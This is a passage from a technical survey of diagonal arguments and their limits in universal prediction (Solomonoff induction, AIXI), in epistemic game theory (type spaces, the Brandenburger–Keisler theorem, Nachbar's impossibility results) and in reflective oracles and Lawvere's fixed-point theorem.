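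Rescaling M's forecasts so that they add up to 1 doesn't help either, because the resulting measure is only limit-computable. Leaving out all programs that eventually get stuck is worse, since for some universal machines the result is not even limit-computable.

The problem can be more severe for richer hypotheses. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers priors over sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. A prior that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic lies beyond all levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, because a formula for it would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. A prior that only has to give probability 1 to every provable sentence can fall within the hierarchy, but it still cannot be computable.

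### How complex a powerful predictor must be

A less ambitious goal is a computable predictor that learns all reasonably simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each of his predictors outputs a single guess for the next bit, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

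Simple predictors can learn some complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, even if it starts with a billion arbitrary bits. But for every predictor p, there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running p on the bits so far and outputting the opposite of its guess, so the sequence is at most a constant c more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so p has complexity above n − c.

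The bound is almost tight. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. A predictor that stores h can run all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed one bit more than the data so far. It then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the data. Eventually only the h endless programs print that many bits, and the predictor stops making mistakes. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, the simplest predictor that works therefore has a complexity between 1,000 and 1,021 bits, up to a constant.

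Legg assumed unlimited time and data, but the lower bound also holds for complexity measures that count running time, provided that flipping a bit adds little to the measured complexity. He answers no to his title question for computable theories, because a short program cannot be a very general predictor.

### AIXI and an opponent like itself

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. In each cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a reward rₜ. An environment ν gives the probability of a series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI's hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable environments in which percepts don't depend on later actions, and ξ is their mixture. If the agent's life ends at time m, AIXI chooses the action aₜ that maximizes

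Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

The sums average over what the agent might perceive, and the maxima assume that it will also choose its later actions well.

When AIXI plays matching pennies repeatedly, its opponent is part of the environment, and the opponent's moves are part of AIXI's percepts. If the opponent is a program, this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses. But if the opponent is another AIXI, the environment has to produce that AIXI's moves, which are deterministic once a rule for ties is fixed. Any deterministic environment in the hypothesis class is computable, since a program can find each percept by waiting until the lower bound on some percept's probability passes 0.5. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that computes AIXI's choices in general.

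How uncomputable AIXI is depends on how it is defined. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the standard version with an infinite future is not even limit-computable, partly because no program can always determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that uses a modified definition of value and accepts any action within a small ε of the best is limit-computable, but it is still harder to compute than its hypotheses.

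Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that a universal predictor needs more computing power than the environment it predicts. A halting oracle lets the predictor handle computable environments, but not every environment that can use the same oracle. They also consider an oracle that reports a program's output and may return either bit if the program never halts. If this oracle's answers are deterministic, a program can make it wrong by querying it about itself and outputting the opposite bit.

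AIXI might still play well against its twin. Its hypotheses include every computable approximation to AIXI, and one of these might predict the twin well for a long time. But realizability fails, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies. To illustrate what can then go wrong, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that uses a single Solomonoff mixture to predict both its percepts and its own actions. In their example, each percept simply repeats the last action. Despite this simple pattern, for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability that the agent assigns to the percepts tends to 0. It is not known whether the agent would ever choose such actions. Rescaling the forecasts to add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments.

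### What Solomonoff induction achieves

Li and Vitányi's standard textbook says that Solomonoff's approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, and Solomonoff himself called it a "gold standard". Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bases its case for the approach on error bounds. In one bound, if a predictor that knows the true computable process makes E errors, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about E plus a multiple of √E.

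Sterkenburg does not dispute the bounds, but he concluded in 2026 that the approach had failed in its aim of meeting Putnam's two conditions, and that there is therefore no universal prediction method. If computability is not required, one could use the plain mixture over computable measures, which needs no semimeasures. But running the method requires stopping the approximation at some point in each round. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there is a sequence that it never learns.

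This also weakens the idea that M is an ideal to approximate, since any computable predictor counts as an early approximation of M for some choice of universal machine. Defenders usually answer that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that they cannot combine this answer with an appeal to computable approximations, because those approximations do not share M's long-run behaviour.

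Sterkenburg is right that universal predictors fall outside the class they predict. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures has a universal element, but its universality concerns the probabilities of whole strings, and a predictor has to forecast the next symbol. Wyeth and Hutter, who defend the approach, agree that AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class. As a remedy, they favour a version with a reflective oracle, which puts the agent and its environments at the same level of computability.

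## Players who must model each other: belief hierarchies and the grain of truth problem

When two AIXIs play matching pennies, neither one's hypotheses include the other. Game theorists meet the same difficulty with players of every kind, because Ann's best move depends on what she expects Bob to do, and his move depends on what he expects her to do. They have asked whether one model can contain all the beliefs such players might have about each other, and whether players who start with poor beliefs can learn better ones.

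### Types and the universal type space

Suppose Ann and Bob are bidding for an oil field that is either rich or poor. Ann has a belief about the field, a belief about Bob's belief about the field, a belief about his belief about hers, and so on without end. This infinite list is her belief hierarchy. In the 1960s John Harsanyi found a way to avoid writing it out, which Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, calls simple and parsimonious. Each player has a set of types, and a type is a probability distribution over the state of the world and the other player's type. For example:

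| Type | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Ann 1 | 0.7 on (rich, Bob 1), 0.3 on (poor, Bob 2) |
| Ann 2 | 0.5 on (rich, Bob 2), 0.5 on (poor, Bob 2) |
| Bob 1 | 0.9 on (rich, Ann 1), 0.1 on (poor, Ann 1) |
| Bob 2 | 0.2 on (rich, Ann 1), 0.8 on (poor, Ann 2) |

If Ann is of type 1, she gives "rich" a probability of 0.7. She also thinks that Bob gives it either 0.9 (with probability 0.7) or 0.2 (with probability 0.3). She thinks that if Bob gives it 0.9, he is sure that her probability is 0.7, and that if he gives it 0.2, he thinks hers is probably 0.5. The four rows also determine the beliefs at every further level.

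They also leave out nearly every belief that Ann and Bob could have. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985), and later Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1993), constructed a type space that leaves out none, the universal type space. They started from the hierarchies themselves. A first-level belief is a distribution over states, a second-level belief is a distribution over states and the other player's first-level beliefs, and so on up. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree, so that someone who gives "rich" 0.7 at the first level also gives it 0.7 at the second. Keep the coherent hierarchies whose owner is certain that the other player's hierarchy is coherent, certain that the other player is certain of this, and so on. All the levels of such a hierarchy then combine into a single distribution over states and the other player's entire hierarchy. Conversely, every such distribution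 yields a hierarchy. With S for the set of states and T for the set of hierarchies,

T ≅ Δ(S × T),

where Δ stands for the set of all probability distributions and ≅ for a one-to-one match that is continuous in both directions. The construction needs a mild condition on S, which any finite set of states meets.

So every distribution over the state and the other player's type is a type. This is closure in a static sense, since types represent beliefs but involve no computation or learning. It doesn't contradict Cantor's theorem that no set can be matched one-to-one with the set of all its subsets, because there are far fewer distributions over T than subsets of T.

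### The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem

Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, proved a result that seems to say the opposite. Their models have no probabilities. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible and rules out the rest, and Bob does the same with hers. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state she considers possible. She assumes it if it is true in those states and in no others. An assumption is therefore a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the rest. The theorem rests on this sentence:

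> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so she believes his assumption is right, which is a contradiction. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she believes his assumption is wrong, which is also a contradiction.

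The formal proof avoids the imprecise word "wrong". Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that, in every state of Bob that Ann considers possible in x, Bob does not consider x possible. Suppose that in some state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. If x₀ is in D, take any state y of Bob that Ann considers possible in x₀. In y Bob assumes D, so he considers every member of D possible, including x₀. But x₀ is in D, so he does not.
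2. If x₀ is not in D, then in x₀ Ann considers possible some state y in which Bob considers x₀ possible. In y Bob assumes D, so he considers only members of D possible. Then x₀ is in D.

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement about one player is true in some state, the other player can assume it. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which applies "and", "not" and "every" to states and to what each player considers possible in them. This is not due to a shortage of states, since a language with finitely many basic terms has only countably many statements, and a model can easily have more states than that.

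The theorem also applies to the universal type space. Here Ann considers one of Bob's types possible if it is in the support of her distribution, meaning that every neighbourhood of that type has positive probability. The universal space has types with full support, and for each type of one player it has a type of the other who is certain of it. Given these types, Brandenburger and Keisler's proof implies that Bob has no type whose support is exactly D. The supports of types are exactly the nonempty closed sets (closed sets contain the limits of their own sequences), so D cannot be closed.

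The universal type space therefore contains every probability distribution, but the players can still describe an assumption that no type of player in it holds. Closure holds if types only have to represent distributions, but fails if, for every set the players can describe, some type of player must also consider exactly that set possible.

Brandenburger and Keisler show that slightly weaker requirements make complete models possible again. If players only need to believe each statement, not assume it, a model can make Ann certain of one of Bob's states in each of her own states, so that every state of Bob's is covered, and do the same for Bob. Complete models also exist if only Ann has to be able to assume everything about Bob, or if the language has no "not". Here "not" plays the role that "+1" plays in the diagonal argument for programs.

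The result matters to game theorists because modern treatments of strategic reasoning assume a type structure that contains all possible beliefs (Friedenberg and Keisler 2020). This assumption is safe only if there is a limit on what the players can express.

### Bayesian players who learn about each other

Players in a type space can have false beliefs. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) asked when players come to have correct beliefs by watching each other. Their players repeat a game forever. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next move after every possible history. Each player knows her own payoffs and has a prior over the others' strategies, which she updates by Bayes' rule. She plays a best response to her beliefs, giving later payoffs less weight.

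The theorem requires each player's prior to give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a grain of truth. If it holds, then with probability 1 every player's forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than some small ε by switching strategies.

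The first half follows from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, since a prior with a grain of truth dominates the true strategies. The second half follows because each player is by then best-responding to nearly correct forecasts.

The survey article *Belief Learning* adds two qualifications. Forecasts become accurate only about what happens, so Ann may be wrong forever about how Bob would answer a move she never makes. The equilibrium is also for the whole repeated game, which usually has an enormous number of equilibria when the players are patient.

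The larger difficulty is satisfying the grain of truth condition. Ann's prior must give weight to Bob's strategy. Bob's strategy is a best response to his own prior, which must give weight to Ann's strategy. If all the priors cover the same class of strategies, that class must contain the best responses to beliefs about its members. This is closure for learning with an extra requirement, because the learners also act on what they learn. A Nash equilibrium is a trivial example, with one strategy per player, but everyone is certain of the others' strategies from the start, so nobody has anything to learn.

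### Grim triggers in the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. For each round t, let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent has defected, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The strategy g∞ cooperates until the opponent has defected, and then defects forever. These strategies are called grim triggers because they never return to cooperation after the opponent defects.

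Suppose Ann's prior covers exactly this class. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so she should do the same. Until then, both players have only cooperated, and her only choice is when to defect if Bob has not done so first. Any such plan is one of the gₜ, so her best response is in the class, whatever weights her prior has.

To see which one it is, suppose that a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Ann thinks it 90% likely that Bob plays g₅ and nearly 10% likely that he plays g∞, with a tiny weight spread over the rest. Counted from round 4:

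- If she defects in round 4, she gets 5 and then 1 forever, which is worth 14.
- If she waits and defects in round 5, the expected value is about 12.4.
- If she never defects first, she gets 30 against g∞ but only 11.1 against g₅, for an expected value of about 13.0.

She does best to start defecting in round 4, so she plays g₄. If Bob has the same prior, he does too. Both had given g₄ only a tiny weight, but that is a grain of truth, and from round 5 on each correctly expects the other to defect forever. If the weights on g₅ and g∞ were swapped, both would cooperate forever.

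Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that the class loses this property if one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has seen a defection may then want to cooperate once, in case the opponent is forgiving, and go back to defecting if the opponent keeps defecting. Neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat does this.

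### Nachbar's evil twins

Some larger and more natural classes also lack the property. Suppose each player in matching pennies is sure that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. Their forecasts then follow Laplace's rule of succession, and they would learn the bias of any actual coin. But unless a player's forecast is exactly 1/2, her best response is to play one side for certain, so neither player is tossing a coin. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as if each were certain of being the more sophisticated of the two. The same problem arises with limited memory. If Ann believes that Bob's strategy depends only on the last k rounds, her best response has to depend on more than the last k.

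John Nachbar had already proved in 1997 that this is no accident of the examples, and the 2005 version of the paper extends the result to players who randomize and who only approximately optimize. Choose for each player a set of strategies that the opponent takes seriously. Nachbar asks for four things:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learnability | When both players use strategies from their sets, each one's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate in nearly all rounds |
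| Caution and symmetry | If one player's set contains a pure strategy (one that never randomizes), the other's set contains strategies that do the same calculation and relabel the result, for example by playing tails wherever the first plays heads |
| Purity | For every strategy that randomizes, the set also contains a pure one that picks only moves to which the original gives at least some fixed probability |
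| Consistency | Each player's set contains a best response to that player's own beliefs |

Caution, symmetry and purity hold whenever both sets consist of all strategies within some standard limit on complexity, such as those with a memory of k rounds or those a Turing machine can carry out. The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match.

1. By consistency, Ann's set contains a best response to her beliefs. If it randomizes, it does so between equally good moves, and purity supplies a pure strategy s that makes only such moves. So s is a best response too.
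2. By caution and symmetry, Bob's set contains a strategy that works out what s will play and then plays the opposite. Nachbar calls it the evil twin of s.
3. By learnability, if Ann plays s against the evil twin, she comes to forecast Bob's moves. She can then see that s is about to lose nearly every round.
4. Tossing a fair coin would let her break even, so it cannot be a best response to go on with s. This contradicts step 1.

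This is Putnam's construction with Bob choosing the opposite bit. Bob's strategy, the "evil twin" of Ann's, need not be more sophisticated than hers, because it does the same calculation with the labels exchanged.

The theorem covers many games besides matching pennies. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee at most −1 with a fixed move, but an opponent cannot hold a player who replies as well as possible below 0. In any game where the first of these payoffs is lower than the second for both players, the four conditions conflict however patient the players are. Such games include rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, in which the players want to agree on something. If the players care little enough about the future, the conditions conflict whenever neither player has a move that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. Defecting is such a move in the prisoner's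 dilemma, so the theorem does not apply there. The grim triggers would fail caution and symmetry anyway, because none of them keeps cooperating with a defector.

Nachbar's theorem rules out a neutral justification for the grain of truth. If players' beliefs are learnable and consistent, they must already exclude some opponents that are no more complicated than the ones they include, so the players begin partly coordinated. Play can still settle down. According to *Belief Learning*, variants of the coin-tossing model converge to equilibrium in many games even though the players' beliefs about each other are never right.

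### Foster and Young's random payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restriction on players' beliefs or how they learn, so forecasts need not come from a prior over strategies. They start with matching pennies and add a small random amount to every payoff once, before play begins. Each player knows her own payoffs but only the distribution from which her opponent's were drawn. A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between her forecasts and her opponent's actual choice probabilities goes to zero.

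Suppose that the players care only about the current round and that both forecast correctly. As with two deterministic machines, they cannot both be playing a fixed move. So at least one, say Ann, is randomizing. A perfectly rational player randomizes only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff.

Suppose Ann gets 1.02 if both play heads and 1.00 if both play tails. She loses 0.99 if she plays heads against tails and 1.01 if she plays tails against heads. She is indifferent between the two moves only if she assigns a probability of exactly 1.99/4.02, or about 0.495, to Bob playing heads. Her forecast depends on the history of play but not on her own payoffs, because Bob does not know them and can react only to her moves. After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible histories, so her forecast is one of about a million numbers, while her point of indifference comes from a continuous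 range. The probability that the two coincide is zero in each round, and therefore also zero across all the rounds of an endless game.

Foster and Young show that even patient players, who are harder to deal with, can't settle into a predictable pattern of moves and responses that involves no randomizing. The game is nearly zero-sum, and each player can secure about zero by tossing a coin, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than zero. Any predictable move would give the opponent a larger gain than that. Both players must therefore randomize for arbitrarily long runs of rounds, and the payoffs that would allow this again have probability zero. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

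When players in matching pennies forecast each other's moves from past frequencies and best-respond, they keep giving substantial probability to one move when the opponent is certain to make the other. An outsider might not notice these errors, because the long-run frequencies of play approach those of the equilibrium.

### What game theorists have given up in reply

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens learnability by requiring only that forecasts become accurate along the play that best-responding players produce. In a game where both players score only when they choose different sides of the coin, if Ann always plays heads, her evil twin does too, and neither ever scores. Norman observes that the twin is hurting himself, so a rational opponent would never behave like that and Ann doesn't need to be able to learn it. He proves that this weaker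 condition and consistency together are enough for play to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

In one of his examples, the players want to choose the same move. Each believes that the other's strategy has a memory of at most some known number of rounds, and treats all such strategies as equally likely. They can randomize until they match and then repeat that move forever. If they never matched, their strategies would stop being good ones, but never matching has probability zero. The players need to know the limit on memory because, without one, two strategies could behave alike for any length of time and then diverge.

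Norman's objection to the evil twin is good for coordination games but does not apply to matching pennies, where the evil twin is just an opponent trying to win. Norman proves that the impossibility still holds in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, at least for impatient players.

Another reply is to give up exact optimization. Foster and Young's proof depends on a player who switches completely from heads to tails when her forecast crosses a threshold. If she instead shifts gradually, so that with ordinary one-dollar payoffs and a forecast of 51% heads she plays heads 52% of the time, this costs her about two cents per round and an opponent can forecast her behaviour. Yuichi Noguchi showed in 2015 that players of this kind, with suitable priors, approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any finite game with smoothly perturbed payoffs. Norman describes these priors as carefully chosen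 to make it rational to search at random for a hypothesis about the opponent and test it. Near-optimal play alone does not avoid Nachbar's theorem, which also covers players who come within a small ε of the best payoff.

Yaw Nyarko, in *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder*, proposes changing what counts as the truth. He argues that when players do not know each other's payoffs, we should look for an equilibrium of beliefs rather than of the "true" strategies, and that under an added condition Nachbar's paradox then disappears. In Foster and Young's game, Ann's 50% forecast of heads can be correct across all the opponents she might have been facing, half of whom are about to play heads, even though the actual Bob is certain to. *Belief Learning* describes the same effect, in which each player keeps learning about the other's payoffs but never learns enough to determine the other's next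 move. Ann is then making the best use of her evidence, but she still lacks the accurate model of Bob that closure would require.

None of these replies provides a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses in every game. Wyeth and colleagues later constructed such a class by giving all strategies access to the same reflective oracle.

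## Reflective oracles

The diagonal argument constructs a program whose output contradicts a definite prediction of that output. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided the contradiction with a reflective oracle, whose answers are sometimes random. The oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that query the same oracle.

### What the oracle answers

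The programs in question can flip a coin with any rational bias, and they can query the oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above or below p, and the oracle answers 1 or 0. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets these conditions for every program M that halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1:

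- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or randomize between them with any odds.

If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 when p is 0.2 and 0 when p is 0.4, but it may give either answer when p is 0.3.

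Each call is a separate random draw, even if a program repeats a query. The probability of answering 1 to each query therefore describes an oracle completely. The definition is circular, because M's output probabilities depend on the answers M gets from this same oracle. It requires only that the answers agree with what programs do when they receive them, and does not explain how to compute them.

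Jessica Taylor's *Forum Digest* (2015) describes how the idea developed. Benja Fallenstein began with agents that reason about each other through a truth predicate in logic, and Paul Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead.

### The liar program

Let L be a program that obtains its own text, queries the oracle on (L, 1/2), and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

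- If x is less than 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so x is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If x is greater than 1/2, L outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so x is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If x is exactly 1/2, L outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is a tie, where the oracle may randomize, so there is no contradiction.

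Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin flip, and L outputs 1 half the time.

The oracle can also answer consistently about more complicated versions of L. If L queries (L, 0.7) instead, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3 and L outputs 1 with probability 0.7. If L makes its original query 101 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, the solution is again x = 1/2. L could rule out every consistent answer only if its output probability jumped past the threshold as x changed. This can't happen if L makes a limited number of queries, because its output probability is then a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities and so changes continuously.

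A program T that queries (T, 1/2) and outputs the answer it receives has the opposite problem. Here x can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there is more than one reflective oracle.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

It is easy to make an oracle consistent for one program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, but a reflective oracle has to be consistent for all programs and all thresholds at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

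They represent a candidate oracle as a point with infinitely many coordinates, each between 0 and 1. One coordinate for each query gives the probability that the oracle answers 1. Another for each program, eval(M), is a provisional value for the probability that M outputs 1. From any such point, two rules determine a set of revised points:

1. The revised answer to (M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is greater than p, 0 if it is less, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
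2. The revised eval(M) comes from running M for a single step and treating the resulting state as a new program N. If the step is an ordinary computation, the revised value is eval(N). If the step is a coin flip or an oracle call, it is the average of the values for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If M has halted, it is M's output.

A point that is one of its own revisions gives a reflective oracle. At such a point, the second rule makes eval(M) agree with what M does, one step at a time, and the first rule makes the oracle's answers agree with eval(M).

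Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists if every point has a nonempty, convex set of revisions and the graph of the revisions is closed, meaning it contains all its limit points. The original theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, so the proof uses an extension to infinitely many.

The liar has a solution only because the rules allow any answer at ties. Rule 1 makes x jump from 0 to 1 as eval(L) passes 1/2, while rule 2 makes eval(L) equal to 1 − x. On a graph, rule 2 is a sloping line that passes through the gap at rule 1's jump. Allowing any answer at the tie fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line crosses at x = 1/2.

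By a stronger form of the theorem, one can fix the oracle's answers to any set of queries in advance, even wrongly, and still choose the remaining answers so that they meet the conditions.

### The finite case as a game

For finitely many queries, John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium is enough to prove that a reflective oracle exists. Suppose there are n queries, the programs in them make no other queries, and each program calls the oracle at most B times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn these queries into a game in which every player chooses 0 or 1.

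Each query (M, p) has a main player, and the oracle will answer 1 with the same probability that this player chooses 1. The player's payoff for choosing 0 is p, and its expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1. The player therefore prefers 1 if that probability is above p, prefers 0 if it is below p, and is indifferent if they are equal, as the definition requires.

But M may make the same query several times and receive independent answers, whereas the main player makes only one choice. So each main player has B copies, which must choose independently but with the same probability of choosing 1 as the main player. An auxiliary player for each copy keeps these probabilities equal. The copy scores a point if it matches the auxiliary player, and the auxiliary player scores a point if it matches the main player and the copy doesn't. If the copy chose 1 more often than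 the main player, the auxiliary player would do best to choose 0 every time. The copy would then switch to 0, so this can't be an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out a copy that chooses 1 too rarely.

Each query has one main player, B copies and B auxiliary players, so the game for n queries has n(2B + 1) players. The liar needs three players, and ten queries with up to five calls each need 110. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can then compute the oracle's answers to these queries.

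### Agents that choose with one query

A reflective oracle also allows an agent to choose its best action without simulating anyone. Suppose that an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and that W(a) is a program describing what would happen if it took action a. W may contain other agents. Let u assign each outcome a utility from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program E that outputs 1 with probability

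(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2,

then queries (E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action. On average, this probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. If action 0 is worth $20 and action 1 is worth $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the $20.

The agent writes E down but never runs it, and it halts after one query. Other programs can therefore run the agent without starting an endless loop of mutual simulation. To choose among three or more actions, the agent compares them two at a time.

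In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the second agent plays heads with probability q, the first agent's E outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2, which equals q. The first agent therefore plays heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. If the first agent plays heads with probability r, the second agent's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. Only r = q = 1/2 satisfies both conditions, so each agent plays heads with probability 1/2, as in the game's Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from coin flips by the agents.

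Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflective conditions on the agents' queries. Conversely, every equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions and rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. They construct this oracle by fixing its answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and using the stronger existence theorem to choose its other answers.

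For example, suppose both agents get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Each agent's E then outputs 1 with the probability that the other plays heads. The game has three equilibria: both play heads, both play tails, or both toss fair coins. Each equilibrium arises under some reflective oracle.

In the authors' view, the theorem gives game theory a foundation in which players need no special status, because an opponent is part of the environment W. The choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach, and the theorem doesn't explain why they should reach that one. Even if matching on heads had ten times the payoff of matching on tails, some reflective oracles would have both agents play tails forever. Nachbar's theorem suggested that players need some coordination before they start, and here a shared oracle provides it.

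### Programs that may never halt

The definition so far covers only programs that halt with probability 1. This is inconvenient for a learner meant to consider every program, because no program can reliably pick out the ones that halt. But the existence proof also assigns a value eval(M) to a program M that might run forever. This value is at least the probability that M outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0.

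Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle picks a value v from 0.3 to 0.5, then answers 1 for thresholds below v and 0 for thresholds above v. This divides that 0.2 between the two outputs, which completes the semimeasure into a probability distribution. The definition in Wyeth and colleagues requires a single switching point. The earlier definition by Leike and colleagues allowed any answer at each threshold between 0.3 and 0.5.

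The completed probabilities do not show whether a program halts. For example, a program might query the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2, run forever if the answer is 1, and output 1 if the answer is 0. The oracle can always answer 1. The program then never halts, and the answer is acceptable because the oracle may assign any output to a program that produces none. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* applies the same idea to programs that print an endless stream of bits. If a program stops printing, the oracle behaves as if the stream continued.

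A program can recover these probabilities by binary search. Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The first query, (M, 1/2), returns 0, so the value is at most 0.5. The query at 1/4 then returns 1, the query at 3/8 returns 0, and so on. Ten queries narrow the value to an interval of length 1/1,024. If a threshold equals the value exactly, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to that value from above or below. The search can't establish that a value is exactly 1/2 rather than very slightly more.

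A program can imitate M without computing the probability that M outputs 1. Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) combines the search with coin flips. After each query, the program flips a fair coin. On heads it stops and outputs the oracle's latest answer, and on tails it continues the search. If the probability is 0.3, the program outputs 0 in the first round with probability 1/2, 1 in the second with probability 1/4, and 0 in the third with probability 1/8. Its chances of stopping with output 1 are 1/4, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 0.3. The procedure halts with probability 1 and takes two queries on average, however long M would run.

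### Lawvere's theorem and its converse

In 1969 F. William Lawvere proved a theorem that covers most diagonal arguments. Let A be a set of programs and B a set of possible outputs, and suppose that e assigns to each program a function from A to B. If every function from A to B is assigned to some program, then every function f from B to B has a fixed point, a value that f leaves unchanged. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, give a proof that takes two steps:

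1. Take the function that sends each program x to f(e(x)(x)). By assumption, this is e(a) for some program a.
2. Apply both to a itself. Then e(a)(a) = f(e(a)(a)), so e(a)(a) is a fixed point of f.

The theorem also holds if "every function" means every continuous function, or every computable one, as long as f is of the same kind. Diagonal arguments use the contrapositive, which is that if some f has no fixed point, then e does not exist. Adding 1 is such an f for whole numbers, and negation is one for the values true and false. The negation case gives Cantor's theorem about sets and their subsets.

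This method fails when outputs are probabilities. Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, because its graph starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it. Negation becomes the function that takes v to 1 − v, whose fixed point is 1/2, the liar's probability. Randomizing helps because it replaces two separate outputs with the whole interval between them.

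Lawvere's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a class of randomizing agents that contains every possible response to its own members, but it doesn't show that one exists. Whether one does is the converse Lawvere problem, which Garrabrant (2017) posed in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*. Agents are points in a topological space X, and an agent's policy is a continuous function from X to [0, 1] that gives its probability of taking an action when it observes a given agent. Garrabrant asks for a space X and a continuous map from agents to policies that reaches every such policy. The same question with the real line as X had appeared ten years earlier in a post on Andrej Bauer's blog *Mathematics and Computation* (2007), because a positive answer would give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map of a solid ball to itself has a fixed point.

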